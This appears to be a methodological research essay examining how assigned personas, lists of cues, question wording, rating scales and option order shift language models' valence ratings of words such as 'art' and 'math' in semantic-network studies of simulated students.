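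The labelling rule could also produce the pattern that Haim and colleagues describe, in which STEM concepts are neutral and the others negative, even if GPT-3.5 had no negative perception of art. Most of the words in their data are cues from science and education or associations with them, so these words largely determine which ratings count as neutral. If GPT-3.5 gave mostly fives to scientific words and mostly fours to "art" and "life", the scientific words would tend to be labelled neutral and the other two negative. The role might still have caused the gap between the fives and the fours, but "GPT-3.5 rated art slightly below science" is a much weaker claim than "GPT-3.5 has a negative perception of art".

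The list is another possible explanation. A model given "art" in a list with physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology might rate it in comparison with them, whether or not it is also given a role. GPT-3.5 could be responding to the list itself, which it had in full before it rated anything, or to its own earlier answers, which accumulated as it went. The result for "life" counts somewhat against the second possibility. "Life" came second on the list, so if GPT-3.5 kept to the order, it had rated only "physics" before it. An effect that builds up over many answers should be weaker for "life" than for "art", which came sixth.

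To separate the role from the list, one needs four conditions. The two studies cover only two of them:

| | One cue per prompt | Ten cues in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Positive frame (2023) | Missing |
| Science persona | Missing | Negative (2025) |

Let $V(\text{role}, \text{list})$ be the average rating of "art" in each condition. The difference between the studies is then

$$V(\text{scientist}, 10) - V(\text{none}, 1) = \big[V(\text{scientist}, 10) - V(\text{none}, 10)\big] + \big[V(\text{none}, 10) - V(\text{none}, 1)\big]$$

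The first bracket is the effect of adding the role to a list of ten cues. The second is the effect of going from one cue to ten without a role. Both contain $V(\text{none}, 10)$, which neither team measured, so either effect could account for the whole difference, or the two could have opposite signs. Separating them is harder than the equation suggests because the model, the interface and the wording also changed, and the published results are verdicts instead of average ratings.

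Haim and colleagues could easily have tested the prompt without the persona by deleting its first sentence and sending the rest another 60 times or so. If "art" had turned positive, the persona would have been the cause of the negative result, at least for that list and that version of GPT-3.5, whereas if "art" had stayed negative, the persona could not have been necessary.

The fourth condition, a science persona with one cue at a time, matters because GPT-3.5 may lower the valence of "art" only when a role makes science important and the cues appear together in a list, where they can be compared. Neither the role nor the list would then have any effect alone, so it would be a mistake to attribute a share of the change to each.

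Haim and colleagues write in their discussion that the role "may" have biased the model, but they are less careful elsewhere. In their results, they treat the negative view of "art" as evidence that GPT-3.5 is vulnerable to bias from task framing when primed to focus on science. In their conclusion, they state that the model's negative perceptions of "art" depend on context. Both claims require a comparison between contexts, and the only one available is with the 2023 study, which differed in all the ways listed above.

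The two studies show only that GPT-3.5 does not produce a positive frame for "art" under every prompt and every method of analysis. Neither the 2023 result nor the 2025 result should therefore be cited as GPT-3.5's general framing of art. The model's average rating of "art" may have hardly changed between the studies, with most of the reversal coming from the words around it. The raw ratings could settle this, and Abramski and colleagues offer theirs on request.

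### The search for a rerun on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on a newer model. Two studies from 2026, both with Stella as an author, come close.

Gariboldi and colleagues used GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to simulate Italian high-school and university students. They gave "art" as a cue to some of their human participants, including 62 high-school students and 10 physics undergraduates. The list for the simulated students had 40 cues, including "creativity" and "passion" but not "art".

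*Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (Haim, Haim and colleagues, 2026) included "art" and "life" among its ten cues. The researchers studied 518 people in Austria, Italy, Singapore and the United States, and had a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, simulate participants matched on nationality, age, gender, field of study and parental education level. They wanted a baseline for the human data, not conclusions about AI systems. They used only one model; in a pilot, larger ones gave noisier and less consistent answers.

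Their public data could still help with the question about "art", because its personas cover many subjects, whereas those in the 2025 study were all scientists. The American participants alone include 63 students in biology, medicine and nursing, 40 in psychology and 8 in art and media. If a science role lowers the rating of "art", the simulated biologists should rate it below the simulated psychologists and art students. The raw ratings would be better for this test, because the researchers filled in missing ratings with a 3 before labelling the words.

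Such a comparison could show whether one role leads to lower ratings than another, but not how Qwen3 rates "art" without a role, because every simulated participant had one.

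## How an assigned persona changes the ratings

Groups of people differ more clearly in their attitudes to mathematics than to art. Gariboldi and colleagues found that Italian psychology undergraduates associated "mathematics" with mostly negative words, while physics undergraduates and working scientists framed it positively. A model that simulates these groups well should therefore rate "math" lower when its persona is a psychology undergraduate than when it is a physics undergraduate or a scientist.

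Without a persona, "math" averaged 1.8 for GPT-3 and 2.0 for ChatGPT, close to the 1.8 of the high-school students whom Abramski and colleagues used for comparison. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 on the same prompt, although its associations still included "anxiety", "intimidating" and "struggle". Switching from ChatGPT to GPT-4 therefore raised the rating by 1.3 points without any persona, so when two persona studies use different models, their ratings may differ partly because of the models.

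### Simulated scientists

When Haim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 science personas, it framed "mathematics" in neutral or positive terms, as real scientists did. If the persona caused the change from ChatGPT's earlier rating of 2.0, it moved the model closer to the people it was simulating. A caricature of a scientist who cares only about science would explain both this result and the negative one for "art", since real scientists share the caricature's view of mathematics but not its view of art.

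However, the list of ten cues and the later version of GPT-3.5 were also changes from the 2023 study, and they are possible causes here, as they are for "art".

### Simulated psychology students

Ciringione and colleagues chose a group much less comfortable with mathematics. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each play 300 Italian students, most of them psychology undergraduates. A program drew each student's gender, age, year of study and socioeconomic background at random and put them into an Italian prompt. The prompt ended with a reminder that the answers should be "original, creative, and consistent with your unique characteristics".

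Each simulated student then did the association and rating tasks for 40 cues and filled in a questionnaire on math anxiety, the tension some people feel when dealing with numbers. Respondents rate how anxious each of 23 situations, such as sitting a math exam or splitting a bill, would make them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Seventy real psychology students did the same tasks with the same cues. A second sample of 57 had a mostly different list of cues, which also included "math" and "anxiety".

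The researchers split each group at its median anxiety score and built a network for each half, using the first sample for the real students. "Math" had a negative label in both halves of the real students. For GPT-3.5 it had a positive label in both halves and was surrounded by mostly neutral words. For GPT-4o the label was negative in the more anxious half, as it was for the real students, but positive in the other half. GPT-3.5 and the less anxious half of GPT-4o also produced associations that are unlikely for a psychology student, such as "number theory" and "differential geometry", which no real student gave.

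The persona does not easily explain GPT-3.5's positive label for "math". Psychology students could plausibly dislike mathematics, and real ones did. Yet the label changed from negative without a persona to positive with one, roughly as it did with the science personas. Something the two persona studies share, such as a long list of cues or a later version of the model, may have mattered more than the role.

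The questionnaire gives a very different picture of the same simulated students:

| Group | Number | Average anxiety score (23 to 115) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students, first sample | 70 | 48.8 | 13.2 |
| Real students, second sample | 57 | 51.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 300 | 74.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 300 | 62.2 | 8.9 |

GPT-3.5 did not produce a consistent picture of someone who fears mathematics. Its simulated students were by far the most anxious about the subject, but they labelled it positive. The real students were the least anxious and labelled it negative.

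"Low anxiety" is also a misleading name for half of the simulated students. Three-quarters of GPT-3.5's students scored 71 or more, while three-quarters of the real students in the first sample scored below 57. Most of GPT-3.5's "low-anxiety" students therefore scored higher than a typical "high-anxiety" real student.

The level of anxiety came from the random profile and from chance in the model's output, since nothing in the prompt set it either. If the questionnaire and the word tasks were separate queries, only the profile connected a simulated student's answers across them. If they shared one chat, the model's input included its questionnaire answers when it rated "math", and a run of fives for anxiety would make a low rating more likely. GPT-4o's split between negative and positive ratings of "math" could have arisen either way, and neither explanation requires the persona to have a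 lasting attitude.

### Predicting math anxiety from the networks

Ciringione and colleagues also asked whether a student's own network predicts that student's anxiety score. They fitted equations of the form

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 L_{\text{anxiety}} + b_2 V_{\text{anxiety}} + b_3 V_{\text{math}} + b_4 L_{\text{math}}$$

where $V$ is the valence label or rating of a word and $L$ is its number of links. They dropped the last term where the equation did better without it. Links to "anxiety" include the student's associations for that cue and any other cues that the student answered with "anxiety". Someone who responds to both "exam" and "statistics" with "anxiety" gains two links.

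Explained variance is the share of the differences in anxiety scores that an equation accounts for. The researchers calculated it for the total score and for three parts of the questionnaire: being tested, everyday sums, and watching other people do mathematics.

| Group | Total | Being tested | Everyday sums | Watching others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students, first sample | 23.8% | 19.9% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
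| Real students, second sample | 34.7% | 40.5% | 27.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

Among real students, the number of links to "anxiety" was a significant predictor in all eight equations. The valence of "math" was significant in only one, which predicted the second sample's anxiety about being tested. According to the paper's abstract, the valence of both words helped predict total anxiety, but neither was significant for the total score in either sample. Even in people, then, a low rating of "math" is a poor sign of math anxiety, because a student may just find the subject dull.

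Anxiety was more closely tied to the valence rating of "math" in GPT-4o's data than in people's. The rating was significant in three of GPT-4o's four equations, where lower valence went with more anxiety. In GPT-3.5's data, neither the valence of "math" nor the links to "anxiety" predicted anything. More anxious simulated students had slightly fewer links to "math", a pattern that did not appear in the real students.

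The researchers conclude that the models lack the emotional experience that ties associations to anxiety in people. The low percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the simulated students varied so little. The number of links to "anxiety" had a standard deviation of 1.91 in the first real sample but only 0.54 in GPT-4o's. A predictor that varies this little cannot explain much of the variation in an outcome, even if the two are closely related.

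The slope of the relationship is a fairer comparison. It can be worked out from the correlation $r$ and the two standard deviations:

$$b = r\,\frac{s_{\text{score}}}{s_{\text{links}}}$$

This gives $0.42 \times 13.19 / 1.91$, or about 2.9 points of anxiety per extra link, for the first sample of real students and 3.4 points for the second. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13, but its slope is about 2.1 points per link. With such a small correlation, the true slope could lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 4, so GPT-4o may or may not match the real students. The large gap in explained variance is at least partly due to a lack of variety among its simulated students. GPT-3.5 more clearly fails to match the real students, because its links to "anxiety" had almost no relationship with its scores.

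### The odd result for "therapist"

Ciringione and colleagues looked at "therapist" because they expected people to see it as positive, and real students did. The more anxious half of GPT-3.5's simulated students framed it largely neutrally. The less anxious half of GPT-4o's simulated students labelled it negative and linked it to negative or ambivalent words.

The researchers suggest that students with little math anxiety may see therapists as irrelevant or unnecessary. This explanation has several problems. People rarely see a therapist about mathematics, and not needing one is hardly a reason to dislike the word. The "low-anxiety" students GPT-4o simulated weren't especially calm by human standards. They were also supposed to be studying psychology, which many people do to become therapists.

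Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o rated "therapist" only a little below the other words. This half had 135 simulated students, and with that many ratings of a cue, even a small gap can produce a negative label. The average rating would show whether GPT-4o gave "therapist" a 2 or closer to a 4.

### The same persona in a newer model

Two studies from 2026 used almost the same prompt with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Gariboldi and colleagues examined school subjects, and Franchino and colleagues examined exams and wellbeing. Both analysed the same collection of human and simulated answers, so they are not independent evidence about the model.

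This time the psychology persona gave "mathematics" a strongly negative aura, which was more negative in the half with higher anxiety scores. Both simulated and real high-school students showed a similar gradient. Given the same persona template and 40 cues, GPT-3.5 had rated "math" positively, with mostly neutral associations, so the effect of a persona evidently depends on the model.

Although gpt-oss-20b came closer to real psychology students on "mathematics", it connected the subject to anxiety much less than they did. Gariboldi and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two semantic frames share by the number of different words in the two combined:

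$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If "mathematics" has the neighbours "fear", "exam" and "number", and "anxiety" has "fear", "exam", "panic" and "sweat", they share two of five distinct words, so $J$ is 0.4. For "mathematics" and "anxiety", $J$ was 0.13 among real psychology students with high math anxiety, between 0.02 and 0.04 among people with low math anxiety, and below 0.02 in every gpt-oss-20b group. Franchino and colleagues found a similar gap between "exam" and "anxiety", with $J$ above 0.13 in the high-anxiety human groups and rarely above 0.04 in the simulations.

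Larger frames share more words by chance, and the human frames were much larger than the model's. Among the more anxious psychology students, "exam" had 155 neighbours and "anxiety" had 252, in a network of 3,475 words. If both sets were random draws from the network, the index would be about 0.03. For gpt-oss-20b, "exam" had 37 neighbours and "anxiety" had 32, in a network of 1,025 words, so the index would be about 0.02. Chance therefore explains very little of the difference between the students and the model.

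The cue lists are a more serious problem. gpt-oss-20b always had one list of 40 words, while the real psychology students had four partly different lists between them. Some of the students' lists included "grade", "school", "stress" and "failure", which were not on the model's list. Franchino and colleagues accept that the academic cues partly explain why people tie anxiety to exams. They argue that the cues cannot be the only reason for the gap between people and the model, because the model saw the same ones, but it did not see those four words.

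The choice of cues matters because links in these networks run both ways. If some students answer the cue "grade" with "exam" and others answer it with "anxiety", then "grade" becomes a neighbour of both words and raises their overlap. A model that is not given "grade" as a cue has fewer chances to make that connection. Franchino and colleagues also contrast people's concrete triggers for anxiety, such as "school" and "grade", with the model's clinical vocabulary, such as "emotion" and "psychopathology". Many of the people were given "school" and "grade" as cues, while the model was given "emotion" and "psychopathology".

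The earlier comparison by Ciringione and colleagues avoids this problem because their first sample of students responded to the same 40 cues as the models. These students connected "anxiety" with exams and tests. GPT-3.5 gave mostly symptoms, such as "tension" and "nervousness". GPT-4o gave symptoms too, but also "test" and "exams", and the more anxious half of its simulated students added "mathematics". So not all simulated students separate anxiety from academic life. A fairer test of gpt-oss-20b would compare it only with the real students who responded to the same list of cues, which the public data should allow.

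### Why a persona might change a rating

One explanation of persona effects is that a model given a role continues the prompt in the way that texts by or about people in that role would. Student forums presumably contain many complaints about statistics from people who have just said they study psychology. A model trained on these forums would assign a higher probability to a low rating of statistics after the words "you are a psychology student".

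It matters whether those texts are by the group or about it. A model might learn what physicists like from their own writing, but articles about physicists may reflect other people's impressions of them. In the gpt-oss-20b data, the real psychology students framed "teacher" negatively, while the simulated ones framed it positively. If the persona drew on students' own writing, that writing came from students unlike the real ones in this data.

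The model may also exaggerate what it has learned about a group. Suppose physics students rate mathematics 4.2 on average and psychology students rate it 3.0, a gap of 1.2 points. A model that gives 4.8 and 2.0 has the order right but more than doubles the gap. It will probably also give members of the same group ratings that are too similar, as GPT-3.5 did with its anxiety scores.

A study of abortion stigma offers evidence that models apply beliefs about groups to individuals. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues had five models complete a questionnaire about this stigma for 627 personas. They varied the personas' race, age, education, religion and reproductive history but kept the questions, their order and the scoring the same. All five models gave higher isolation scores to personas with less formal education. Four gave Black personas significantly higher scores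 than White personas for worry about other people's judgment, whereas in the human reference data the difference went in the opposite direction.

A general belief that Black women face harsher judgment could lead a model to reverse the direction of a difference found in the survey, whether or not that belief fits the women surveyed. A model that only reproduced each group's survey answers would preserve the direction. However, Sharma and colleagues caution that the reference figures come from one sample of US clinic patients at one point in time. Their study also measured stigma, not the valence of words, so it supports this explanation for "math" only by analogy.

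The remaining possibility is that the model infers from the persona what the researcher expects to find. People in experiments sometimes work out the purpose and answer accordingly, and a model can do something similar if its training data contain enough descriptions of experiments. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, discusses a study in which GPT-4 was often good at ranking the likely effects of different treatments in survey experiments. This shows that a model can anticipate results, but not that it adjusts its own answers to match them.

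The prompts for the simulated psychology students asked for answers consistent with the profile, which is close to telling the model to let the profile affect its answers. The questionnaire had 23 questions about math anxiety, and if it was in the same chat as the word tasks, it gave the model a strong hint about why someone wanted a rating of "math". Such hints do not always work, since GPT-3.5's label was positive when the obvious expectation was a negative one.

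These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions:

| Test | The model draws on text by the group | The model exaggerates a stereotype | The model follows the researcher's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the gap between two personas with the gap between the real groups | About the same size | Too large | Depends on the hints |
| Use words on which a group's views differ from its reputation | Ratings follow the group's views | Ratings follow its reputation | Depends on the hints |
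| Remove the questionnaire and the request for consistency | Little change | Little change | The persona has less effect |

Text about a group has no separate column because it could produce either of the first two patterns, depending on how accurate the text is. "Art" is a useful word for the second test because real scientists like it, but GPT-3.5's existing negative rating could also come from the long list of scientific cues.

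The first test needs a check on how the model uses the scale. A model that gives many ones and fives will exaggerate every difference, including the one between "holiday" and "tax" under a single persona. The exaggeration would point to stereotyping only if it were specific to differences between personas.

Researchers could also state an expectation outright, for example by adding to the prompt that they expect high ratings for mathematics. If the ratings rose, that would show that the model responds to stated expectations, but it would not prove that the model inferred an unstated one in the original experiment. Removing hints is therefore the better test.

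### Isolating the persona

The studies of simulated psychology students had no condition without a persona, so they cannot show how much the persona changed any rating. Deleting the persona, the obvious control, would remove both the information about psychology students and the instruction to play somebody, so it would not separate their effects.

A neutral persona can help show whether a rating changes because of the specific persona or because of role-play in general. The researcher could compare the original psychology-student prompt with one that has no role, one that begins "you are a person taking part in a survey", and one that assigns a job unrelated to mathematics. If the psychology persona lowered the rating but the neutral one gave the same rating as no role, the description of the student would be responsible. If all the roles moved the rating by the same amount, the change would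 come from role-play in general and would not show what the model associates with psychology students. The model, the cues and the rating scale would have to stay the same throughout.

The profiles may also be too thin to have much effect. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* used interviews with staff of after-school programmes to predict their answers to a questionnaire about exercise. The content of the interviews brought the models' answers closer to the staff's than demographic details did, though the models' answers still varied less than the real ones. A simulated student whose profile mentioned a bad experience with a maths teacher might therefore differ more from the rest than one whose profile gave only an age and a family income.

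Gariboldi and colleagues simulated high-school, psychology and physics students using the same prompt template and list of cues, so the personas differed mainly in their course of study. The simulated psychology students framed "physics" much as real ones did, with negative or mixed associations. The simulated physics students framed it neutrally, while real physics students framed it positively.

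This looks like an effect of the course, but there were only 10 simulated physics students, against 316 for psychology. In a group of 10, most associations have fewer than three ratings and so count as neutral, which means the neutral frame might be a result of the small sample. To check, one could draw 10 of the simulated psychology students at random, label their words by the same rule, and repeat this many times. If "physics" usually came out neutral for them too, the small sample would be enough to explain the apparent effect of the course.

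Ciringione and colleagues may already have the data for a better experiment. They assigned each persona's gender, age and family background at random, but only to add variety, and did not analyse the effects. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the average ratings of "math" from simulated women and simulated men would estimate the effect of changing only the gender in the prompt. With about 150 of each, and assuming the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of 0.3 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

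## Question wording, rating scales and the order of items

A persona is usually only a sentence or two of a longer instruction. The two studies of "art" also differed in question wording and in the number of cues per prompt. Both used a scale from 1 to 5, so the scale can't explain why their results differ.

### Sentiment, valence and stance

"Sentiment" can mean a feeling or an opinion. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. Researchers who distinguish the two use "valence" for the emotional tone and "stance" for the writer's position on a particular target. The two can also differ in response to a single word. Someone may feel uneasy on reading "chemotherapy" and still be in favour of the treatment.

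Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, tested how models understand the terms "sentiment", "valence" and "stance". GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B classified tweets using a separate prompt for each term. People had already labelled 2,390 tweets about politicians by whether the tweet's author supported the politician, opposed them or expressed no opinion. All three models matched these labels best with the stance prompt, second best with the sentiment prompt and worst with the valence prompt.

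The models' sentiment labels mostly agreed with their valence labels, though less often for tweets they labeled positive. Sentiment labels agreed much less often with stance labels. Burnham estimates that a researcher who asks for sentiment to measure opinion will get the right label at most about two-thirds of the time.

On another 2,000 tweets with human valence labels, the valence prompt did slightly better than the sentiment prompt for every model. Some of this gain may come from clearer instructions, because only the valence prompt described its concept. Burnham tried only one wording for each concept, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models.

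Researchers who collect human word ratings usually ask about feelings. In a large 2013 study, Warriner and colleagues asked people to rate "how you felt while reading each word" (instructions reprinted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, 2024). Abramski and colleagues asked a similar question, about the sentiment a word inspires. Haim and colleagues asked the more open question of how "you perceive" a word. A scientist could take this as a question about their feelings, or about how much "painting" matters to their work. Because the wording allows both readings, the scientist persona may have influenced which one GPT-3.5 used.

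### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Replacing valence with stance changes the question. Replacing "rate" with "score" should not, and mostly it doesn't. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families many versions of the same questions. Three of their six datasets had factual questions with a fixed answer. The other three asked for opinions or values, including items from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. For each question and each kind of change, they calculated

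$$C = \frac{\text{number of versions that received the most common answer}}{\text{number of versions}}$$

If nine versions out of ten receive the answer "agree", $C$ is 0.9. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. The averages were:

| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Some words, for near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| The instruction, for a logically equivalent one | 0.943 | 0.928 |
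| Spelling, with small mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| The instruction, for a paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| The labels of the answers | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| The order of the answers | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Synonyms had little effect on answers to factual or opinion questions. Changes in presentation had more effect, especially on opinion questions. Kamal and colleagues suggest that having a right answer keeps the model's answers stable on factual questions, whereas on opinion questions the model may treat labels and layout as hints about how to respond. A valence rating is closer to an opinion, since there is no correct rating for a word like "art".

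Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, provide further evidence that rewording matters little. They had three recent models predict how individual people would answer questions about new kinds of vehicle, given some of each person's other answers. As a check, they tried four versions of the system prompt on 100 respondents. Each version told the model to be a consistent survey respondent but explained consistency differently. Agreement with the real answers, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.568 to 0.585 for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 0.605 to 0.621 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 0.532 to 0.564 for Mistral 4 Small. A fifth version, which told the models to contradict the earlier answers, produced negative values for all three (−0.33 to −0.45), so the differences between the other four were not small because the models ignored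 the system prompt.

This check has two limitations. The prompts also contained half of each person's answers, which probably constrained the predictions more than the system prompt did. Kappa compares each version with people, not the versions with one another. Two versions that are each right on 60% of the questions could give the same answer to every question, or different answers to as many as 80% of them.

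### The numbers on the scale

The rating scale has a larger effect than synonyms do. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers or any number in the range, and were either signed (such as −2 to +2) or unsigned (such as 1 to 5). To compare them, the researchers converted each score $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ into

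$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. They also divided the range into equal thirds, which for sentiment stand for negative, neutral and positive.

Changing any one feature of the scale moved scores by an average of 0.085 to 0.098, or about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It also moved 18% to 20% of the texts into a different third.

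Rounding explains part of this. A text with an unrounded score of 0.7 gets a 4 on a five-point scale, which counts as positive, but a 2 on a three-point scale, which counts as neutral. If scores were spread evenly, rounding free numbers to a three-point scale would shift them by 0.125 on average and put 17% of texts in a different third. The actual shift was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding should shift scores by only about 0.01 and change the category of about 2% of texts, but the models' scores shifted by 0.078 and 18% to 20% of texts changed category. Some of the remaining difference could be due to chance, because the measure does not subtract the variation between two runs on the same scale.

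Sentiment was the most stable of the three tasks, with 8% to 10% of texts changing category, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity. Toxicity ratings were especially sensitive to negative numbers. On signed scales, the models put more texts in the most toxic third, apparently because they treated 0 as "not toxic" although it was the middle of the range. Negative numbers affect people's ratings too. When researchers in 1991 relabelled a scale from 0 to 10 as −5 to +5, people chose the lower half less often, because a negative number suggested the opposite of the quality rather than just its absence.

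A signed scale suits valence better than toxicity, because valence has two opposite ends. Jo and colleagues found that a detailed scoring guide made almost no difference to how much the scale affected the ratings.

Scales can also be reversed, so that lower numbers mean more of the quality being rated. Warriner and colleagues' scale went from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), so a model that treats high numbers as good would give "holiday" a 9, the rating for complete unhappiness. Kriegmair and Wulff kept a reversed scale in their prompt for arousal, where 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm. They then subtracted each answer from 10, which corrects the ratings only if the model followed the labels.

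Reversing the response scale can change a small model's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of the answers from Phi-3-mini. Even after conversion back to the original scale, the averages under the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The model seemed to favour whichever options came later in the list.

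Larger models' ratings are less sensitive to changes in wording and scale. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate two courses of action in each of 20 moral dilemmas. The prompts varied the length and direction of the scale and the wording of the question. Huang subtracted one course's rating from the other's to get a preference between −1 and 1. The typical spread in preference across equivalent prompts was 0.14, while preferences across the dilemmas covered the whole range.

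### Yes, no and the position of an answer

The same models were much less consistent when they had to answer yes or no. Huang asked whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A model that answers "yes" to the first question should answer "no" to the second. Let $d$ be the probability that a model answers "yes" to the first question minus the probability that it answers "no" to the second. A consistent model scores 0, one that always answers "yes" scores 1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

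A model with a low $d$ might dislike the word "yes", or it might prefer whichever option comes second. To separate these, Huang also printed the two options in the opposite order. If $d_1$ is the result with "yes" first and $d_2$ the result with "no" first, then

$$d_1 = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)}_{\text{pull of the word}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2)}_{\text{pull of the position}}$$

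One ambiguity remains, because "yes" is both a word and a verdict. A third set of prompts therefore used neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict. Any preference left after balancing the labels and their order is a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. Three of the models show how different the results can be:

| Model | $d_1$ | Word | Position | Preference for affirming |
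|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly every question, partly because "no" was listed second. Luna appears unbiased on the yes/no questions, but it strongly tended to affirm when the options were lettered. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this tendency in the yes/no version. If the pattern also holds for questions about words, Luna would tend to agree that "art" is positive and, when asked separately, that "art" is negative.

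These pulls were strongest where a model's numeric ratings of the two courses were close. When a model clearly preferred one, it gave the same verdict on both questions. A yes/no bias should therefore not change the verdict on "torture", but it may change the verdict on a mildly pleasant word. Having Sonnet 4.5 reason before answering moved its $d_1$ towards zero by 0.70, but reasoning did not remove every pull in every model. Free-text answers worked better. When a second model sorted them by the decision they stated, the results agreed well with the numeric ratings (median correlation 0.87).

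Forced choices also discard information about degree. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model put nearly all its probability on one answer in 17 of 18 pairs of yes/no questions. Swapping the answer labels changed several of the study's results.

The evidence on the order of options is more mixed than the very low values in Kamal and colleagues' table suggest. If the researchers rotated four options through every position, a model that always picked the same position would score 0.25, so 0.328 would mean that the content of the options hardly affected the choice. But even the factual questions scored only 0.485, which is surprisingly low for models that should know many of the answers. The researchers report tracking the correct answer through the reordering "when one exists", and an opinion question has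 none. If they compared letters instead of the answers behind them, a model that always chose "agree" would look inconsistent, because "agree" would be A in one version and D in another. The raw answers would show whether this lowered the scores.

Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, although 12 of the runs reversed the order of the options. The average pull towards the first option was 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23 points on yes/no questions. *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed a scale running from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and its main measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584. However, changes on individual questions can cancel out in an overall measure like this.

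Position bias is a greater danger in studies that ask a model to choose between "positive", "neutral" and "negative" than in studies that ask for a number from 1 to 5. A prompt that asks for a number has no list of answers to shuffle, though the direction of the scale can still introduce position bias.

### The other words in the prompt

Judgments can also depend on what else the prompt contains. A contrast effect makes an item look worse beside better ones and better beside worse ones. An assimilation effect moves an item's rating towards those of its neighbours. If "art" would get a 3.5 alone, contrast might lower it to 3 in a list of well-liked words, while assimilation might raise it to 4.

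People show both assimilation and contrast. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, but 57% did after a question about Al Gore. Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% after Clinton. Each man's rating moved towards the other's, which is assimilation. Ratings on a scale often show contrast instead, because people judge each item against the range of items they have seen.

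The closest test with models used money instead of words. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how happy or unhappy they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 to +50. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 did this in three ways. They rated each amount in a separate prompt, or one by one with their earlier ratings in view, or all together in a single prompt. The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of the rating grows with the amount $x$ as $x^{\rho}$. An exponent near 0 means that the amount hardly matters, and an exponent of 1 means that twice the money gets twice the rating. The last column of the table follows from the exponents:

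| What the model had in view | Exponent $\rho$ | Rating of £12 relative to £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16 to 0.20 | about 2 times as strong |
| Its earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
| All the amounts | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

When the models rated a win of 20 pence on its own, the rating was half as strong as for a win of £12. The rating fell to almost nothing when they rated it alongside larger wins, which is a contrast effect. Rating everything together also changed the answer format to a numbered list, which could have encouraged the models to spread out their ratings. But the middle condition kept the original format and still showed part of the effect.

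Contrast effects may be weaker for words than for amounts of money. A model can calculate that £3 is a quarter of £12, but it can't compare "art" and "physics" in this way. The ratings of money also stretched without changing order. The Kruskal-Wallis rule uses only the order of ratings, so if every rating in a forma mentis study stretched in the same way, the valence labels would stay the same apart from the effect of ties. The label of "art" could change only if the list moved the ratings of "art" relative to those of other words.

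Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, show that lists do affect items individually. They had five small open-weight models judge 2,000 items in each of three tasks, in random batches of 25, and then shuffled the items into new batches. They counted how often a model's decision changed, for example from harmful to harmless or from below four stars to four or more. For comparison, they made small edits to the prompt, such as rewording the instruction or renaming the items:

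| Task | Decisions changed by a new batch | Decisions changed by the most disruptive small edit |
|---|---|---|
| Judging harm in online comments | 13.0% to 16.2% | 4.4% to 6.5% |
| Grading short answers | 10.7% to 21.7% | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| Giving reviews one to five stars | 2.9% to 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.2% |

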